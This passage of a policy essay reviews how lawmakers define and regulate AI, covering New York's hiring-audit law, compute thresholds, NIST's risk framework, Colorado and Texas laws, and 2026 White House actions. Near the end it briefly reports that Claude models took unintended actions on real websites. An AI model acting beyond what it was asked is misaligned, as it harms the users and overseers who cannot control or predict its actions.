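New York City provides an example of such a plan. In 2021, two years after its task force failed to agree on a definition, the city passed Local Law 144 on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools derived from statistical modelling and data analysis as well as machine learning, so it can apply to a simple scoring formula.

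The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules defined that word narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors needs no audit.

Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, while others may have used no such software or decided that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell which, because each employer judges for itself how much weight it gives the score.

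The city followed O'Shaughnessy's advice quite closely by pairing a broad law with a precise agency rule. The rule gave applicants little protection because it depended on a fact that only the employer knows. Requiring every scoring tool to be registered, including those exempt from audits, would have made the exemption easier to check.

### Counting computing power

Lawmakers have tried using numerical thresholds to define the most advanced models. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

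A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, so it offers the certainty that O'Shaughnessy saw as the strength of technical definitions. It also has the weakness he described. Weitzel points out that OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, gained much of its ability from extra computation done after the user asks a question, which a limit on training does not count. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within four months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading ones and reported a training cost of about $5.5 million.

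That comparison is a little unfair, because DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and experiments. But the model would have escaped the newer limits as well. It used 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per piece:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

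To deal with this problem, the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as the model's abilities and number of users. Under California's law, a state department recommends changes each year, and legislators decide whether to make them. The EU's arrangement is closer to what O'Shaughnessy advised and looks better suited to a fast-moving technology, although Weitzel doubts that any regulator can keep up.

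### "Super Intelligence"

O'Shaughnessy also warned that when policymakers say "AI" for what researchers call machine learning, they bring to mind "systems with superhuman capabilities rather than narrow and fallible algorithms".

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026, in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'", that the order leaves the legal definition unchanged, so the definition covers the same systems as before. Agencies may now describe even a program that sorts their mail as "Super Intelligence" in official documents, and a citizen who reads this could easily trust the program too much or fear it for the wrong reasons.

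## What did he say about the NIST framework and the US approach, and what happened next?

In two 2023 articles, O'Shaughnessy and his Carnegie colleagues described NIST's AI RMF as voluntary guidance that could later support binding rules. Colorado and Texas later passed laws that offered companies some legal protection for following the framework or one of its Profiles. But Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the protection in Texas is narrow. In 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework, and NIST does not appear to have finished.

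### How the framework works

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023. It is meant for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI, in any industry. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, which include reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. It then groups the work of achieving them into four functions. A hospital that wants software to predict which patients will miss appointments might use them like this:

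- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** Staff work out whom the software affects and what could go wrong. It might, for example, be less accurate for patients with few past visits.
- **Measure:** They compare its predictions with what patients actually did, separately for different groups, and keep checking once it is in use.
- **Manage:** They deal with the most serious problems first and plan what to do if the software fails.

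Governing goes on all the time, while the other functions can apply to one system at a particular stage of its life.

None of this is compulsory. Tabassi's testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described NIST as a "non-regulatory agency", and NIST cannot fine a hospital for ignoring its advice. The framework also doesn't set a minimum standard, so the hospital could complete every step and still accept a high error rate.

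The framework describes AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", and according to Weitzel's survey, "engineered" could cover even a sundial. Such breadth is harmless in voluntary guidance but would matter if a legislature copied the wording into law.

### Congress, the White House and the agencies

In their May 2023 article, Pouget and O'Shaughnessy argued that the US had done more about AI than people looking for an American version of the EU's AI Act assumed. Congress had funded research and helped the government use and manage AI, but had avoided new rules for companies. Its laws mentioned bias and privacy without specifying what anyone had to do about them.

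They called the AI RMF "emblematic" of this light touch. The framework describes ethical problems and the trade-offs between them in some detail, but leaves each organisation to decide what to do. NIST even encourages organisations to use only the parts that suit them.

The Blueprint takes firmer positions than the AI RMF. The AI RMF helps a company find the risks that matter to it, while the Blueprint tells the company how to make some of the choices and gives examples of past mistakes. It lists protections people should be able to expect from automated systems, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A group of Republicans in Congress rebuked the White House for it, while other critics called it toothless. The White House office that wrote it only advises the president, and the document carries a disclaimer at the front that it is not official policy. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy thought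 somebody would have to make these judgments eventually, and that the executive branch would do so if Congress didn't.

The binding instructions about algorithms that a 2023 executive order on racial equity gave agencies drew on the Blueprint. The two authors found that the Blueprint had more in common with guidance from Trump's first term than the rhetoric suggested. Both administrations treated unfair algorithms as a problem, although Trump's officials also said that AI might reduce discrimination.

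Agencies carried out these policies unevenly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was already working out how the job discrimination laws it enforces applied to hiring software. But the White House budget office was more than a year late with guidance on the government's own use of AI. Police and national security agencies were largely free to set their own procedures, and an agency that ignored the guidance faced little pressure to change.

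Pouget and O'Shaughnessy thought the AI RMF might still lead to binding rules. NIST had published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and later executive orders, legislation and a national strategy referred to it. They added that it was far from clear whether the same would happen with AI. The precedent is also weaker than it sounds, because a law can refer to a framework without requiring anyone to follow it.

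### Broad tools for narrow rules

Three months earlier, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had argued that good regulation needs both horizontal and vertical elements. Horizontal regulation covers many uses of AI with one law or tool, while vertical regulation sets separate rules for particular uses or types of AI. One law cannot give precise instructions for every use, but a new law for each use would be messy for companies and regulators.

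The EU's AI Act takes a largely horizontal approach. It sets general requirements for each of its four risk levels, but expert standards bodies write most of the technical detail. Industry has tended to dominate these bodies, so O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warned that weak standards could weaken the whole law.

China, by contrast, started with regulations for specific uses of AI, one for recommendation algorithms and another for deepfakes and similar content. Only the first deals with the workloads that algorithms set for delivery workers, and only the second requires consent from people whose faces or voices a program alters. But both require developers to register their algorithms in the same government database, which works as a horizontal tool because it applies across both kinds of algorithm.

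O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought the AI RMF resembled tools of this kind. A hospital regulator and a bank regulator could both start from its method and add their own requirements, much as O'Shaughnessy had advised legislatures to pass broad statutes and let agencies fill in the detail. But Chinese officials get information from their country's registry because companies have to use it, whereas American regulators learn nothing about a company from the AI RMF unless another rule makes the company report.

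Pouget and O'Shaughnessy also warned that general principles might never lead to binding rules unless agencies had the money to adapt them and felt pressure to do so. Some agencies have since acted within their own sectors. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers human oversight, testing and internal audit, and extends the checks banks already make on their models. This fits Pouget and O'Shaughnessy's prediction that agencies would take the most concrete action.

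### New Profiles

NIST has used the AI RMF as a base for more specific guidance. In June 2023 it set up a working group on generative AI, which attracted about 1,000 volunteers, and in July 2024 it published a generative AI Profile. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, this Profile helps organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI and suggests ways to manage them. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note (an early outline) for a Profile on critical infrastructure.

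In 2024 the State Department published the *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which shows organisations how to use the four functions to check whether their AI could violate people's rights. O'Shaughnessy's job at the department dealt with the human rights effects of technology, but the OECD catalogue's description of the Profile names no authors, so there is no good reason to credit him with it. The catalogue invites users to send in their experiences but lists no use cases for the Profile.

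These documents support the idea that a general framework can be adapted to particular problems. But the Profiles are all voluntary too, so a regulator or legislature still has to decide whether to turn any of their advice into a rule.

### Colorado's reward, and its repeal

In 2024 Colorado went further than any Profile by passing what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the country. The law required businesses to take "reasonable care" when they used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a business could show this care by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. The framework stayed voluntary, but a business that ignored it would have needed another defence.

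Pouget and O'Shaughnessy had raised the possibility of binding rules that built on the framework, but Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators delayed the start to June 2026 and then replaced the law in May, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The new version drops the duty to keep a risk management programme and instead requires businesses to tell people when they use automated technology in such decisions. If a decision is unfavourable, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

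The new law also changes what counts as a regulated system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summary defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to help decide something about an individual. This definition would probably cover a simple formula like the UK's grading algorithm, which the EU's definition might miss.

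Goodwin, a law firm, expects businesses to keep using risk frameworks anyway. The new law stops developers and their customers from using contracts to shift liability for discrimination, so each will want proof that it was careful. That seems plausible, although Goodwin is paid to advise such companies.

The new duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them. Draft rules in October kept the January date, and the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the office. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between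 the final rules and the first obligations.

### A narrower defence in Texas

A Texas law that refers to NIST's work has been in force since January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) quotes a clause that protects a company if it "substantially" complies with the latest version of the generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. The clause also mentions "an internal review process", though the law firm presents compliance as a defence in itself. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the defence as applying to companies that discover a violation in certain ways. A company therefore probably has to both follow a framework and discover the violation through its own review.

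The reward is smaller than it looks, because much of the law is about deliberate wrongdoing. It bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. But risk management is most useful for catching unintended bias. A company whose hiring software accidentally disadvantages older women may not have broken this law, in which case it would not need the defence.

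The federal government could also override the law. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott wrote that if federal law later barred states from enforcing AI rules, Texas agencies should protect the state's federal funding.

### Trump orders a revision

Pouget and O'Shaughnessy wrote that the AI RMF carefully avoided drawing lines that might upset either party. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House still told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy had warned that a change of administration could make US policy hard to predict.

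NIST has been slow to comply. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as still to come, and over the summer it said on its website that work was in progress. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, last changed on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework and to the concept note on critical infrastructure. As of early December, there is no sign of a finished revision.

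Deleting a few references might not change much in practice, because fairness could stay on the list of desirable qualities and employers would still have to obey discrimination law. But the Texas defence refers to the latest version of the generative AI Profile, so if NIST rewrites that document too, it will change what companies in Texas have to follow, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

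### Does following a framework prevent harm?

There is very little direct evidence that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reduces the harm AI systems do. Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, told Congress that the framework had been "exceptionally well-received" and that organisations in the US and abroad were adopting it. This shows that people found it useful, but not that their systems did less damage. Its effect would be hard to measure, because organisations can use as much or as little of it as they like and need not report the results, so a researcher could not easily tell users from non-users, let alone compare their records.

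O'Shaughnessy's view of soft law suggests that such a framework is most likely to help where companies and regulators want roughly the same thing. A company has good reason to fix a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, because the mistakes cost it money. It has less reason to look for bias in its hiring software, since the harm falls mostly on rejected applicants, who may never learn what happened. New York's experience with hiring software is discouraging, because few employers published audits even under a binding city law.

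Voluntary guidance can still gain some force through the courts. NIST has drafted separate guidelines on AI and cybersecurity, based on its Cybersecurity Framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat them as the normal standard of care. A company that suffered a breach might then have to explain to a judge why it ignored them.

### The superintelligence commentary

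In September 2023 O'Shaughnessy wrote about policies based on fear of AI that far exceeds human ability. He wanted policymakers to ask whether this fear was diverting resources from existing problems, whether people were using it to justify costly policies, and whether it was excluding important voices from the debate, such as civil rights groups, which have no seat at the National Security Council.

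He criticised the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House that year, because they covered only models more powerful than any then available and promised little about products already on sale. He also opposed requiring a government licence to train advanced models, because small firms and open-source developers would struggle to compete.

His technical doubts have held up less well against the results of 2026. He questioned whether more data and computing power would keep producing better models, and he credited AI's scientific discoveries to the people who set up the problems. In November 2026, the evaluator METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that OpenAI's base models had been improving at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. The same month, OpenAI released AI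 solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation, in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!"

He also doubted that companies could keep paying for ever more computing power. So far they have, though they have borrowed a lot of money to do it. His complaint about unreliability still partly holds. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

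O'Shaughnessy's objection that a licence would burden small firms holds however capable AI becomes. But he also expected measures aimed only at superintelligence to bring "minimal benefits", and that view is much harder to defend now.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor"). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

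These promises are easier to check than anything in the AI RMF, because they have dates and involve outsiders. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the value of the audits will depend on what those standards require. The public may not see much of the detail. In August, the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

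A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still face legal trouble if it misled its customers. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices laws, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards are failing (Smalley 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). A similar case over a promised audit could be brought only after a company had advertised the promise and broken it, and by then the harm might already have happened.
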